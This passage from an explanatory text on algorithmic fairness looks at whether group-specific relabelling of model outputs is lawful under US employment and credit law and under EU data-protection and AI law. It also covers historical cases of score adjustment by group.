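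Employers might once have hoped to defend group-specific decisions as voluntary affirmative action under EEOC guidelines from 1979, which allowed reasonable measures when an employer's own analysis found an adverse impact. The agency has now rescinded those guidelines, citing among other things the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell summarises the holding as requiring the same standard of evidence from every plaintiff who alleges disparate treatment. A member of group A who lost a job offer to a relabelling rule would therefore not have to meet a higher standard for belonging to a majority. According to FindLaw, former officials point out that the Supreme Court has not overturned *Weber* and *Johnson*, its older decisions on voluntary plans. They think the rescission increases the legal risk for employers who adopt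 such plans.

None of this changes the statute. Disparate-impact liability remains in Title VII, private plaintiffs can still sue, and the ban on group-specific cutoffs stands.

### US credit law

The lender in the running example would face a similar obstacle. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars creditors from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless another law permits or requires it.

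Guessing a person's group from their surname or with a language model does not get around this. Under the official commentary, using a neutral-looking criterion is discrimination if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the creditor designed or applied it to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. A relabelling rule based on predicted race fits that description closely.

Age is a partial exception. A statistically sound scoring system may use age as long as age doesn't count against applicants who are 62 or older, and a creditor may consider an elderly applicant's age to favour them. If group B were the applicants aged 62 or older, the parity rule, which only adds approvals in B, would come much closer to what the regulation allows.

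In 2026 the CFPB made two changes that bear on fairness corrections. A final rule of 22 April deleted the "effects test" from the regulation and declared that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule also barred creditors from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide eligibility for special purpose credit programmes, which lenders had used to reach underserved groups. It took effect on 21 July. By then the agency had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

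It is uncertain whether the change will last, because courts may not accept the agency's reading of the Act (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations sued in Massachusetts to stop the rule. This was the second suit against it (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). Rouzer (2026) gives the plaintiffs' case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for one of the organisations representing them.

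A victory for the plaintiffs would restore a legal reason to measure and reduce gaps between groups. It wouldn't make group-specific relabelling lawful, because a separate provision bans considering race or sex in a decision.

### Auditing with group data and deciding with it

A lender can measure a gap using group data on past applicants, but to close it by relabelling, the lender needs to know the group of every new applicant. Regulation B distinguishes these uses by letting a creditor use some otherwise forbidden information to test its own compliance but not to evaluate an application. Using group data for fitting is harder to classify. If a lender uses the data to choose between two models, then applies the chosen model without knowing anyone's group, it never considers an applicant's group in a decision. The relevant section of the regulation doesn't specify whether that choice counts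 as part of a self-test.

A lender can also fit a relabelling rule with group data but use the same probabilities for everyone. In the running example this achieves very little:

| Criterion | Errors with group-specific probabilities | Errors with the same probabilities for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 594 | 900 |
| Equal opportunity | 632.5 | 900 |
| Equalised odds | 670 | 900 |
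| Accuracy equality | 640 | 727 |

For the criteria with 900 errors, exact equality forces the rule to ignore the predicted label, and the best such rule rejects everyone. Only accuracy equality allows a useful rule, which keeps each positive label with a probability of about 0.45. Since relabelling mostly can't reduce a gap without using group membership at decision time, a lender that can't use it should instead change the model's features or training, which can.

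### European Union law

European law also distinguishes between studying bias and deciding by group. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, who may process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many used for hiring and credit scoring.

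The provider may use these data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are inadequate for the purpose. It must restrict access to them, must not pass them on to other parties, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

These conditions suit a provider that fits or audits a model once, but they are a poor fit for relabelling, because the rule needs each new applicant's ethnic origin for as long as it is in use. The permission also covers only providers, while the organisation that relabels may be a bank that bought the model. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to deployers and to other AI systems.

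Being allowed to process the data also doesn't make it legal to treat people differently. If the groups are men and women, the restrictions on special categories of data don't apply, but equal-treatment law does. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums, even though the difference rested on statistics.

### Group-specific adjustment in use

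Organisations adjusted results by group long before machine learning. In the 1980s the US Employment Service, which referred jobseekers to employers, converted scores on its General Aptitude Test Battery into percentiles within each racial group. Someone at the 70th percentile of one group ranked equally with someone at the 70th percentile of another. If an employer takes everyone above a given percentile, each group has the same selection rate, so the conversion achieves statistical parity through a separate raw-score threshold for each group. It involved no randomisation, because a score with many values produces few ties. The practice reduced the test's disparate impact and provoked the ban of 1991.

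Many American employers, especially police forces, still set different pass marks for men and women on physical tests so that the two sexes pass at roughly equal rates. This lets them keep a fitness requirement while reducing its disparate impact. The FBI required 30 push-ups of male trainees and 14 of female trainees, and a man who managed 29 sued. In 2016 a federal appeals court overturned a ruling in his favour, reasoning that different standards can be lawful if they reflect physiological differences and require equal effort. These pass marks are deterministic too, and the court's reasoning is of little use to a lender because it concerns physical differences, not differences in how well a model predicts.
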